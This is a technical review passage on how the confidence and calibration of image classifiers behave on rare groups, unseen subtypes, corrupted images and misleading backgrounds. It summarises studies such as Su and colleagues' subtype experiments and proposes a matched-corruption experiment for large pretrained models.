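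The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets to study how well they perform on small groups. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 95.1% and an ECE of 3.3%, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.6%. The smallest group makes up 0.9% of the training images. If it is also the worst group and is equally rare in the test set, a model with a confidence of 1 on all its images would add only about 0.3 points to overall overconfidence.

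Yang and colleagues also compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the lowest overall ECE was the worst. Averaged over the datasets, it gave a worst-group accuracy 17.9 points lower than the best possible stopping point did. The gap was 10.2 points for stopping at the highest overall accuracy and 2.4 points for stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class. A half-trained model can be well calibrated because it is unsure and often wrong, which may explain why the ECE rule did badly.

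Yang and colleagues describe the correlation between expected calibration error (ECE) and worst-group accuracy as negative and call it a trade-off, but because lower ECE is better, a negative correlation would mean that the two improve together. Their results for individual training methods show both patterns, so overall ECE is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a method that gives more weight to groups with larger errors raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but ECE rose from 3.3% to 8.0%. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0%, and ECE fell from 12.9% to 7.1%.

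ECE measured within each group is again biased upward when the group is small, so raw differences between groups mix miscalibration with sample size, as *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023), calibration on medical images looked worse for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people, but the difference disappeared once the researchers cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one. Average overconfidence within a group does not have this upward bias, because chance deviations in opposite directions cancel, but it is still noisy when the group is small.

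### Rare groups, unseen subtypes and unknown classes

A rare group appears in few of the training images. An unseen subtype appears in none of them, but one of the model's labels still fits it. An unknown class, such as those in ImageNet-O, fits none of the model's labels.

A model should have low confidence on every image of an unknown class, but it can have high confidence on an unseen subtype of a known class if its answers are usually right. A user therefore needs the model's confidence to match its accuracy, and a warning that the subtype is new would not be enough.

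*BREEDS* (2020) introduced test sets for unseen subtypes that use existing, unaltered photographs from ImageNet, whose class hierarchy groups many classes under broader categories. A network learns to name each category from some of its classes and is then tested on the remaining classes. People did about equally well on both sets of classes, so the unseen ones are not simply harder to categorize.

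Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods for protecting accuracy on rare groups. Many improved worst-group accuracy when the problem was a spurious cue or a rare label, but there was almost no gain when the test images came from groups absent from training.

### Confidence on unseen subtypes

All of that work on unseen subtypes concerns accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) also measured confidence. They trained each network on some subtypes from each broad category, held out the rest, and compared its performance on new photographs of the seen and unseen subtypes.

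Their largest test set, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, such as "dog" and "fungus". The seen subtypes are 383 of ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, and the unseen ones are 3,872 other classes from the full ImageNet. Two more sets, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, come from BREEDS. They cover 17 categories of living things and 26 of man-made things, with two seen and two unseen subtypes per category. The fourth, iNat-25, uses iNaturalist photographs of 6,854 species in 25 biological orders, with half the species seen and half unseen. CIFAR-100 served as a low-resolution check.

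Su and colleagues trained five architectures from random weights: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a small ConvNeXt. They used only AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet-50 on the other datasets. Drift is accuracy lost minus confidence lost, as it was for corrupted images.

| Test set | Accuracy, seen and unseen (%) | Mean confidence, seen and unseen (%) | Drift (points) | AUROC, seen and unseen |
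|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0, 60.7 | 93.4, 82.3 | 19.2 | 0.93, 0.78 |
| Living-17 | 89.2, 56.8 | 93.4, 84.4 | 23.4 | 0.93, 0.75 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0, 45.3 | 88.1, 71.8 | 22.4 | 0.92, 0.76 |
| iNat-25 | 76.2, 63.6 | 86.6, 82.9 | 8.9 | 0.90, 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7, 44.8 | 90.9, 78.5 | 27.5 | 0.89, 0.73 |

On ImageNet-25, the ResNet-50 was nearly calibrated on seen subtypes. On unseen subtypes, it was right 61% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.82. Compared with seen subtypes, its accuracy fell by about 30 points but its confidence fell by only 11, and its expected calibration error rose from 2.5% to 21.7%. The unseen subtypes were not chosen based on any model's mistakes, so the selection effect behind part of the gap on ImageNet-A does not arise here.

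The other architectures behaved similarly. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS sets, and by 7 to 13 on iNat-25, while confidence fell by 2 to 16 points across all these datasets. The smaller drop in accuracy on iNat-25 may reflect its denser coverage, since each order has about 137 seen species on average. The published values come from single training runs, but a second set of starting weights gave similar gaps.

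Newer designs were no safer. The vision transformer's ECE rose more than any other model's on ImageNet-25 and Living-17. Su and colleagues report the same for Nonliving-26, but their results show a slightly larger rise for ConvNeXt there. These transformers are a poor guide to pretrained ones, because even on seen subtypes, the Nonliving-26 transformer was only 63.2% accurate and had an ECE of 21.2%.

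About half of the ResNet-50's predictions on unseen ImageNet-25 subtypes had a confidence above 0.93. Su and colleagues did not count how many of these predictions were wrong. Calculating an upper bound as we did for ImageNet-A, the model made such confident errors on at most about 25% of the images. It misclassified 39% of the images in total.

Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers to reject. Su and colleagues report that the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, rose 18-fold on ImageNet-25, from 0.011 to 0.196. Most of that rise follows from the loss of accuracy. For a perfect ordering at accuracy $a$, the area is one minus the value given earlier for AURRA, or

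$$1 - a + a \ln a,$$

which is about 0.004 for the seen subtypes and 0.090 for the unseen ones, a 21-fold rise. By the same adjustment as for AURRA, the network's ordering achieved about 92% of the possible improvement over a useless one on seen subtypes and about 65% on unseen ones. The ranking therefore did get worse, but much less than an 18-fold change suggests.

### The same loss of accuracy from corruption

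Su and colleagues also compared the effects of unseen subtypes and corruption at equal losses of accuracy. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities to the photographs of seen subtypes. For each corruption, they then estimated the severity at which the ResNet-50 would lose as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes. For example, if blur lowered accuracy by 25 points at severity 3 and 35 at severity 4, a loss of 30 points would correspond to severity 3.5, and the matching loss of confidence would be halfway between the losses at severities 3 and 4.

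The comparison includes only types of corruption whose mildest severity lowered accuracy less than the unseen subtypes did and whose strongest severity lowered it more. The corruption values in the table are averages over these types.

| Test set | Types of corruption that qualified | Confidence lost to corruption (points) | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
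| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNat-25 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Corruption thus lowered the network's confidence more than unseen subtypes did on every test set, but still not enough to match the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, which leaves a drift of about 11 points under corruption and 19 on unseen subtypes. Corruption that reduced accuracy by the same amount would therefore produce more than half of the overconfidence found on unseen subtypes.

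The example of the cow on the beach suggests that the two differ because a sharp picture of an unfamiliar animal still contains strong evidence, some of which may favour the wrong category.

Matching makes this comparison much fairer than comparing raw drops in confidence, but it has limits. Su and colleagues ran it only on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Averaging over types of corruption hides how much they differ, and some types may lower confidence no more than unseen subtypes do. The iNat-25 result is based on only three types of corruption, because most of the others reduced accuracy too much even at their mildest.

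The two sets of photographs also differ in ways other than the change being studied. The corrupted images are copies of the seen ones and keep their labels, whereas the unseen subtypes need new photographs. Doubtful labels on the new photographs can lower measured accuracy without lowering the network's confidence. ImageNet-25 also has separate categories for "cat" and "big cat", so some errors may come from how the dataset divides its categories.

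### Categories with many seen subtypes

The averages for ImageNet-25 hide large differences between categories. The list shows several of them for the ResNet-50.

| Category | Seen subtypes | Accuracy, seen and unseen (%) | ECE on unseen subtypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7, 96.0 | 2.2 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7, 91.3 | 3.5 |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3, 81.3 | 7.0 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3, 49.7 | 27.5 |
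| Big cat | 3 | 96.0, 5.3 | 80.6 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9, 17.3 | 56.3 |

The network labelled only 5.3% of the images of unseen big cats correctly. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its mean confidence on these images was about 0.86, and it must have mislabelled at least 47% of them with a confidence of 0.7 or more.

Across the 25 categories, overconfidence on unseen subtypes tended to be lower when the model had seen more subtypes (rank correlation −0.82). Accuracy on seen subtypes did not help predict overconfidence once Su and colleagues accounted for the number of subtypes. When they kept only the half of the categories with more seen subtypes, average overconfidence fell from 21.6 to 10.2 points. The number of seen subtypes still predicts overconfidence only weakly for any single category, as fish and vegetables show.

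The number of training images confounds the correlation. ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs per class, so a category with 117 subtypes has about 117 times as many training images as a category with one. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they fixed the number of images per category and varied only the number of subtypes those images covered.

| Seen subtypes per category | Accuracy, seen (%) | Accuracy, unseen (%) | ECE, unseen (%) |
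|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 | 25.8 |

The difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes fell from 30.6 points with one subtype to 22.6 with four. This is good evidence that variety itself helps, over the small range tested. Variety seems to reduce overconfidence by raising accuracy, not by lowering confidence. In the main results, ECE nearly equals confidence minus accuracy. If that also holds here, mean confidence on unseen subtypes rose from about 59% to 72%, but accuracy rose even more.

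### A theory of inflated training scores

Su and colleagues suggest that a theory about rare classes may explain their results. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) study a linear classifier that separates two classes, as the last layer of a neural network does. In their model, each class is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. When there are enough dimensions relative to the number of training points, a flat boundary can separate all the training points by class even though the two clouds overlap.

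Let a positive score mean that a point lies on the correct side of the boundary. For a new point, the score is approximately

$$s_{\text{rare}} = m - b + G \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_{\text{common}} = m + b + G,$$

where $m$ is the separation the classifier has learned, $b$ is how far the boundary has shifted towards the rare class, and $G$ is random variation with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a training point, the score is approximately $\max(\kappa, s)$, where $\kappa$ is the margin, the smallest score of any training point. Fitting has raised every score that would have been below the margin.

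When $m = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.7$, for example, the classifier gets every training point right but mislabels 31% of new points from the rare class and 7% from the common one. It has raised the scores of 58% of the rare class's training points, compared with 21% of the common class's. Lyu and colleagues explain this difference by a limit on the total adjustment to scores. A rare class has few points, so raising their scores uses up little of that total.

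They found the same pattern when they trained a last layer on features from frozen pretrained networks, for example to separate pictures of dogs from a smaller number of pictures of deer. In simulations, calibration worsened as one class became rarer, even after they moved the decision boundary to give both classes the same error rate.

The theory fits unseen subtypes only loosely. It concerns classes with their own labels, whereas a subtype shares its label with others, and an unseen subtype has no training images whose scores could be inflated. The theory could still explain errors on rare groups, because it shows how a classifier can fit rare examples confidently without learning to recognise new ones. Lyu and colleagues set out to explain why rare classes lose more accuracy, although Su and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that under-represented groups become overconfident without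 losing accuracy.

### Recalibration and detection

Su and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out photographs of seen subtypes and applied it to unseen ones. For the ResNet-50, this lowered ECE on unseen subtypes from 21.7% to 17.8% on ImageNet-25, from 27.6% to 19.6% on Living-17, from 26.5% to 18.7% on Nonliving-26 and from 19.3% to 8.3% on iNat-25. The large improvement on iNat-25 came mostly from removing overconfidence that the network also had on seen species, where its ECE fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. On the four main test sets, ECE still differed between seen and unseen subtypes by 3.3 to 19.4 points across all architectures.

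They also tried vector scaling, which fits a separate correction for each label. For the ResNet-50 it did slightly better than temperature scaling on ImageNet-25. On the other three main sets it did worse on both seen and unseen subtypes, possibly because it fitted the held-out photographs too closely.

Fitting a temperature on the unseen subtypes, using their correct labels, lowered ECE on those subtypes to between 2% and 5%, so a single number can correct most of the average overconfidence. But that temperature was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for seen subtypes, and applying it to seen subtypes raised their ECE to about 10%. A user would therefore have to know which photographs show unseen subtypes to choose the right temperature.

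Su and colleagues tested whether three common scores for spotting unfamiliar images could distinguish unseen subtypes from seen ones. AUROC measures how well each score does this. The first score was the model's confidence. The second, the energy score, combines all the model's raw scores into one number. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of the nearest category.

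For the ResNet-50, confidence and energy separated seen from unseen subtypes with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 on the three sets from ImageNet and 0.56 on iNat-25. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of seen-subtype images, low confidence caught only 12% to 16% of the unseen-subtype images on the ImageNet sets and 6% on iNat-25. When Su and colleagues kept only images that the network had labelled correctly, the AUROC of both scores fell by at most 0.04, so the scores reflected novelty and not only errors.

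The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.45 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Training a network only on broad labels does little to separate the subtypes within a category. Su and colleagues suggest that the network's features group all the subtypes together, including the unseen ones.

### What changes with pretraining

The results so far on confidence for unseen subtypes come from networks trained from scratch on at most about 490,000 photographs. Su and colleagues ran one test with pretraining, in which they froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained a new last layer on the categories of ImageNet-25. The unseen subtypes in ImageNet-25 are not among those 1,000 classes, so they were still new to the network.

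| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 | From scratch | Pretrained and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on unseen subtypes (points) | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence lost on unseen subtypes (points) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in ECE (points) | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, unseen subtypes | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, corruption | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance | 0.45 | 0.75 |

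Even this modest pretraining removed a third of the calibration gap. Accuracy fell almost as much as before, so the gap shrank mainly because the network's confidence dropped more on unseen subtypes. Its features also made those subtypes much easier to detect.

For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained network lost 0.56 points of confidence under corruption and 0.52 on unseen subtypes, so the contrast between the two nearly disappeared. The claim that models lose confidence on visibly damaged images but not on unfamiliar subtypes therefore holds for the network trained from scratch, but largely fails for the only pretrained network that Su and colleagues tested.

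How much each response contributed to the convergence is less certain. The table suggests that pretraining made confidence more responsive to subtypes and less responsive to corruption. But the value of 0.76 for corruption before pretraining is higher than the ratio of about 0.6 from the matched comparison, in which the network lost 18.6 points of confidence for about 30 points of accuracy, probably because the two calculations used different corruptions or severities. If 0.6 is the better baseline, pretraining hardly changed the response to corruption, and nearly all of the convergence came from the change in the response to subtypes.

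The experiment also changed two things at once, because only the pretrained network was frozen. Su and colleagues partly tested the effect of freezing on CIFAR-100 and the BREEDS sets, with networks trained from scratch. Learning the seen subtypes first and then freezing the network changed the calibration gap by less than 6 points, in no consistent direction. Pretraining is therefore the more likely cause on ImageNet-25. However, the seen test photographs also come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network may have already trained on some of them, which could have raised its confidence on those.

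### Larger pretrained models

Almost no everyday subtype is unseen for a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. Even ImageNet-21k covers most of the classes that ImageNet-25 treats as unseen. So the practical question is how these models behave on subtypes that are rare in pretraining or missing from fine-tuning.

Roschewitz and colleagues come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned four pretrained encoders (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE, the last of which learned by filling in masked parts of images) on Living-17 and on Entity-30, a BREEDS set with 30 categories. On these subtypes, as on other shifts, the pretrained encoders had an advantage over models trained from scratch. Based on a further experiment, the researchers attributed this advantage to pretraining rather than to the encoders' larger size.

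The pretrained models were also more accurate, which by itself tends to lower ECE. Roschewitz and colleagues do not report separately how far confidence and accuracy fell on the held-out subtypes, or how calibration differed between categories. They also pool results across all 182 classes in their wildlife-camera test, which comes from WILDS, a collection of real distribution shifts.

*Plex* reports that larger vision transformers, and those pretrained on more data, are better calibrated on average across six shifted test sets, but these sets do not isolate subtypes. It also suggests that reliability depends on how closely a task resembles the pretraining images. Its examples of less familiar material include pet breeds missing from the pretraining labels.

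Yang and colleagues measured only the accuracy of large pretrained models in each group. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of a vision transformer rose from 51.2% with ImageNet pretraining to 69.9% with ImageNet-21k and 82.7% with 3.6 billion Instagram images. Large-scale pretraining did not guarantee high accuracy, since a transformer that started from CLIP's weights reached only 40.4%. By the two-label bound used earlier for Waterbirds, that model was overconfident by at least 9.6 points in its worst group.

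Su and colleagues report that *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* found that a correction fitted at one level of a label hierarchy also worked at another. This gives some reason for optimism, but transfer between levels is easier than transfer to unseen subtypes, because changing "sparrow" to "bird" changes the labels but not the kinds of object in the pictures.

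Adapting a well-calibrated model to some kinds of object can damage its calibration on others. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and learns better captions from a small number of labelled images. *M-PFT* (2026) tested it on ten datasets of similar-looking classes, with some classes held out from tuning. On the held-out classes, zero-shot CLIP had an average ECE of 4.43%, and tuning with a method called CoOp raised it to 12.63%. Each held-out class had its own caption, so these were not unseen subtypes within a broader label.

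*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examined how frozen vision-language models abstain within groups of images. On Waterbirds, answering fewer images sometimes raised the error rate among the worst group's remaining answers. This can happen when a model is more confident in its errors on a group than in many of its right answers. Suppose a model labels 100 images in a group and makes 40 errors, all with a confidence of 0.95. Of its 60 right answers, half have a confidence of 0.95 and half 0.70. A threshold of 0.9 removes 30 right answers and no errors, so the error rate rises from 40% to 57%.

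## Whether behaviour on corrupted images predicts behaviour on harder ones

The results on corrupted images invite an inference about harder ones:

1. Large pretrained models lower their confidence as corruption lowers their accuracy.
2. They do so because corruption weakens the visible evidence.
3. Harder images weaken the evidence in the same way.
4. Confidence will therefore fall on harder images too.

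### What might carry over

A claim that calibration "transfers" from corrupted images to harder ones can mean three things. The ranking of models may carry over, so that the model that is least overconfident on blurred pictures is also least overconfident on pictures of cows on beaches. The size of the calibration error may carry over. Or the rate at which confidence falls with accuracy may carry over, so that a model that loses 0.6 points of confidence per point of accuracy under blur does the same on harder images. Inferring a model's behaviour on harder images from its behaviour on corrupted ones requires the third.

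Suppose two models, J and K, are calibrated on ordinary images, and each loses 30 points of accuracy on blurred images and 30 on images with misleading backgrounds. J's confidence falls by 24 points on blurred images and 12 on misleading backgrounds, which leaves it overconfident by 6 and 18 points. K's confidence falls by 18 and 6 points, which leaves it overconfident by 12 and 24. J is less overconfident than K on both kinds of image, so the ranking carries over, but the amount of overconfidence triples for J and doubles for K.

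A model can also be equally overconfident on corrupted and harder images by coincidence. For example, suppose a model is calibrated on clean images. If blur lowers its accuracy by 20 points and its confidence by 10, and harder images lower its accuracy by 10 points but leave its confidence unchanged, it is 10 points overconfident on both.

### Why confidence falls under corruption

Confidence falls when images are corrupted, but usually less than accuracy does. The pretrained ResNet-50 in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* lost 0.56 points of confidence for every point of accuracy it lost. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt drifted less than older networks, but encoders for satellite images became badly overconfident under artificial cloud. So the first premise is true of some large models and only partly true of others.

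There is some evidence that corruption works by weakening the visual signal. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors become less spread out as corruption gets more severe, both within classes and between them. If this shrinkage halves the differences between the scores, it has the same effect as a temperature of 2. For the classifier with scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "dog", "wolf" and "fox", confidence in "dog" would fall from 0.84 to 0.63.

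That only follows if the vectors gather at a point about equally close to every caption. If noisy pictures all end up near the caption for "window screen", CLIP could label them all as window screens with high confidence.

A rival explanation is that the models' training data included images with similar corruptions. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood, so a model that often mislabels blurred photographs during training learns to be less confident on them. This does not necessarily make it less confident on images with misleading backgrounds.

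*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) indirectly supports this explanation. It compares models trained on real photographs with models trained on computer-generated pictures, which mostly lack noise and blur. MoCo v3, trained on photographs, scored 76.7% on clean images and 57.1% under one type of noise. SynCLR, trained on generated pictures, scored 80.5% on clean images but 43.2% under the same noise. This suggests that models handle corruption well partly because they have seen similar flaws in training, although the comparison covers only accuracy and generated pictures differ from photographs in other ways too.

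### Weaker evidence and contrary evidence

The third premise is the least secure, and a small model shows why. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common labels. Let $s$ be the right label's score minus the wrong label's score, so the classifier is right when $s$ is positive and its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|s|})$. Suppose also that $s$ varies from image to image with a normal distribution of mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Among the images with $|s| = t$, the classifier is right on a share of

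$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2mt/\sigma^2}}.$$

It is calibrated when $2m = \sigma^2$ and overconfident at every level of confidence when $2m$ is smaller than that.

The table compares a corruption and a misleading cue that each lower accuracy by 24 points. The corruption shrinks both the mean and the spread of $s$. The misleading cue, like the beach behind the cow, favours the wrong label by 20 to 1. This subtracts 3 from every image's $s$ and leaves the spread unchanged.

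| | Mean of $s$ | Standard deviation of $s$ | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Wrong at 0.9 or above, share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.3% |
| Corrupted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.4% |
| Misleading cue | 1.5 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 10.9% |

This corruption makes errors more than four times as common but confident errors rarer. The misleading cue produces as many errors as the corruption does, but about 30 times as many confident ones.

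In this model, overconfidence depends on whether the spread of the scores narrows. Noise that lowered the mean to 1.5 but left the standard deviation at 3 would cause exactly the same overconfidence as the cue, and something close to this may happen in networks that drift a lot under corruption. Conversely, a hard photograph that offers little evidence for any label would affect the scores as blur does.

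Real hard images can have weak evidence for the correct class or misleading evidence for another. In many ImageNet-A photographs, the object is small. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues also described many cases of misleading evidence. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. A classifier confidently labelled one picture "banana" but labelled it correctly once the colours were changed.

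Other cases are harder to interpret. As an alligator swam through a series of frames, the predicted label jumped between unrelated classes, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Such jumps would be expected if the network scored several classes almost equally, but if its scores swung widely between frames, it could also jump from one confident error to another.

CLIP confidently labelled an apple "iPod" because of a paper label, which is the clearest counterexample in a large pretrained model. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, though it may hold for small objects and some unusual viewpoints.

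### Robustness measured by accuracy

Researchers have tested the step from synthetic to natural images far more often for accuracy than for confidence. The largest early test, by Taori and colleagues, covered 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. More accurate models usually do better on every test set, so the researchers first removed that effect. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on ordinary images, using only models with no special training for robustness. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

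$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

They then asked whether models that were unusually robust to corruption were also unusually robust on unaltered images.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruption |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 |
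| ImageNet-A | none observed |

The value for ImageNet-V2 is low partly because there was little to predict. In the best case that Taori and colleagues describe on this dataset, the loss of accuracy fell from 8.6 points to 7.5, and an accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of nearly half a point from chance alone.

Video frames often contain motion blur and compression, which may explain the higher correlations on video test sets. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points of accuracy on YTBB-Robust. But in general, training on a corruption that resembles natural changes is not enough to make a model robust to them. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated better than most with robustness on natural test sets, yet training on either gave no substantial effective robustness on those sets. Training on one type of corruption also did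 not help much with other types.

The one notable exception was the combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, which gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested such methods on ImageNet-A, using a ResNet-50 each time.

| Training method | What it does to the training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
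|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing special | 2.17 |
| Adversarial training | adds tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors | 1.68 |
| Style transfer | repaints them with textures from artworks | 2.30 |
| AugMix | blends several altered copies of an image | 3.8 |
| Cutout | hides random regions | 4.4 |
| MoEx | swaps statistics of internal features between images | 5.5 |
| Mixup | blends two images and their labels | 6.6 |
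| CutMix | pastes part of one image into another | 7.3 |

Style transfer greatly improves accuracy on synthetic corruptions but added only 0.13 points on the adversarially filtered images. CutMix and Mixup did best, perhaps because they train the network on objects with unrelated surroundings. A method could also gain a few points just by making a network's errors less like those of the ResNet-50s used to select the images.

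These results are dated, since they come from 2021 or earlier and most of the models were trained only on ImageNet. They also provide little direct evidence about confidence, because a model can get every image in a test set wrong and still have suitably low confidence in its answers.

### Later tests on pretrained models

CLIP models can also be robust to one kind of shift without being robust to another. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on natural photographs from LAION, on renditions such as drawings, or on a mix. The training data changed effective robustness on renditions and sketches but hardly affected it on natural photographs.

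*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its method, which adapts CLIP to unlabelled test images as they arrive, does well on corrupted images and also beats the strongest rival method by 0.8 points on ImageNet-A, 0.7 on ImageNet-V2, 1.1 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on a set of sketches. But the model adapts to each test set separately, so these results show that the method helps on both kinds of image, not that a fixed model's robustness carries over from one to the other. The method is a form of information maximisation, which usually rewards confident predictions on single images, so it could raise both accuracy and overconfidence.

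Corruption can also help predict which individual images a model will get wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers, including image-text models and models trained without labels. They corrupted 1,000 photographs in 18 ways. For each model, they ranked the images it had originally labelled correctly by the average probability it gave the true label after corruption. They then checked the model's answers on photographs of the same pictures taken from a screen or a printed page.

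| Ranking used to choose the riskiest 20% of images | Failures found, screen (%) | Failures found, print (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label under corruption | 67 | 45 |
| Confidence on the original image | 58 | 36 |
| Average over milder, natural transformations | 60 | 37 |

These figures are for mild recapture conditions. A random choice would find about 20% of the failures, so most of the improvement over chance comes from confidence on the original image, and corruption adds 9 points. The corruption scores did worse when Wei and colleagues reassigned them to other images of the same class, so the scores reflect something about each image as well as its class.

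This is good evidence that behaviour under corruption carries over to real damage, in line with the results on video frames. Photographing a printed page degrades the image with glare or blur but doesn't add misleading cues, such as a beach behind a cow, so the result doesn't extend to images with such cues.

### Estimating lost accuracy from lost confidence

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, came closest to testing the response of confidence itself. Their aim was to estimate a network's accuracy on new images without labels. For 12 ImageNet networks, they measured how much mean confidence fell on corrupted images and fitted a straight line that predicts the loss of accuracy:

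$$a_0 - a_s \approx \alpha + \gamma\,(c_0 - c_s).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the line would describe a model with no drift. If confidence responds the same way on other images, a line fitted on corrupted images should also work on them.

| Test images | Accuracy lost (points) | Mean error of the line's prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Other types of corruption | 33 | 3.9 |
| Six natural test sets | 23 | 5.0 |
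| ImageNet-A | 87 | 38.9 |

The line worked nearly as well on the natural sets (versions of ImageNet-V2, video frames, renditions and sketches) as on new corruptions. Its errors were largest on the renditions and sketches.

The line fitted on corrupted images failed badly on ImageNet-A. If all its errors were underestimates, it predicted a loss of about 48 points, while the networks actually lost 87. Fitting the line on natural test sets instead reduced the error only to 29.3 points.

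Part of that failure comes from the filtering, because most of the 12 networks resemble the ResNet-50s used to select the images. The failure is therefore weaker evidence about misleading cues than the size of the error suggests.

The line was also less useful for networks trained with AugMix. For one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, it estimated accuracy less well than mean confidence did. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting the line on corrupted images misleads when a network has been trained to resist corruptions. The same could happen with CLIP and other models trained on web images, since those images include plenty of noise and blur.

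### The case for transfer

The ranking of model families seems to carry over, since the vision transformers and MLP-Mixers that performed best on corrupted images were also among the best on natural test sets. Minderer and colleagues conclude that one can "reasonably hope" for good calibration on unanticipated shifts as well.

This is compatible with the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found, because they removed the effect of accuracy on ordinary images and Minderer and colleagues did not. More accurate models tend to be better calibrated on every shifted set, so the rankings may persist largely because some models are better at the task.

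Rankings of calibration methods are less stable than rankings of model families. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that researchers had tested most methods for calibration under shift only on synthetic corruptions. On eight tasks with realistic shifts, these methods did not necessarily perform much better than simpler ones. Pretraining helped on these tasks, so its advantage is not limited to corrupted images. However, these results do not show that a model's calibration error will be the same size under synthetic and realistic shifts.

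Two results support the stronger claim that confidence responds to harder images as it does to corrupted ones. ConvNeXt drifted little on either corrupted images or ImageNet-A, and pretraining nearly removed the difference Su and colleagues had found between corruption and unseen subtypes.

Both results are encouraging, but each comes from a single network. The pretrained ResNet-50 still lost only about half as much confidence as accuracy, so a model can respond similarly to corrupted and harder images and be overconfident on both. Su and colleagues list the behaviour of foundation models and vision-language models as an open question. Neither result isolates the effect of misleading backgrounds, where the case against transfer is strongest.

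### An experiment on large pretrained models

A direct test would extend the matched comparison of Su and colleagues to several large models, such as CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv3 with a trained last layer, and ConvNeXt. Researchers would first fit a temperature for each model on ordinary photographs, using the same list of labels as the tests, so that every model starts with little average overconfidence.

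The harder images should include familiar objects on misleading backgrounds, objects at unusual angles, and rare subtypes. They should be chosen without using any model's errors. To test misleading backgrounds, an image editor would place each object in a misleading scene and also in a new scene of its usual kind. The second picture would be the baseline, so that any damage from editing affects both.

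The researchers would then corrupt the ordinary images in small steps and find, for each type of corruption, the severity that lowers accuracy as much as the harder images do. Matching a small drop like the one on iNat-25 would require very mild corruption. The corruptions should include distortions that rarely appear on the web, such as the mosaics of LAION-C.

With 5,000 images in each set, the difference in overconfidence between a corrupted set and a harder one would have a standard error of about one point. That is small enough to detect a difference like the 8-point one found between corruption and unseen subtypes in networks trained from scratch.

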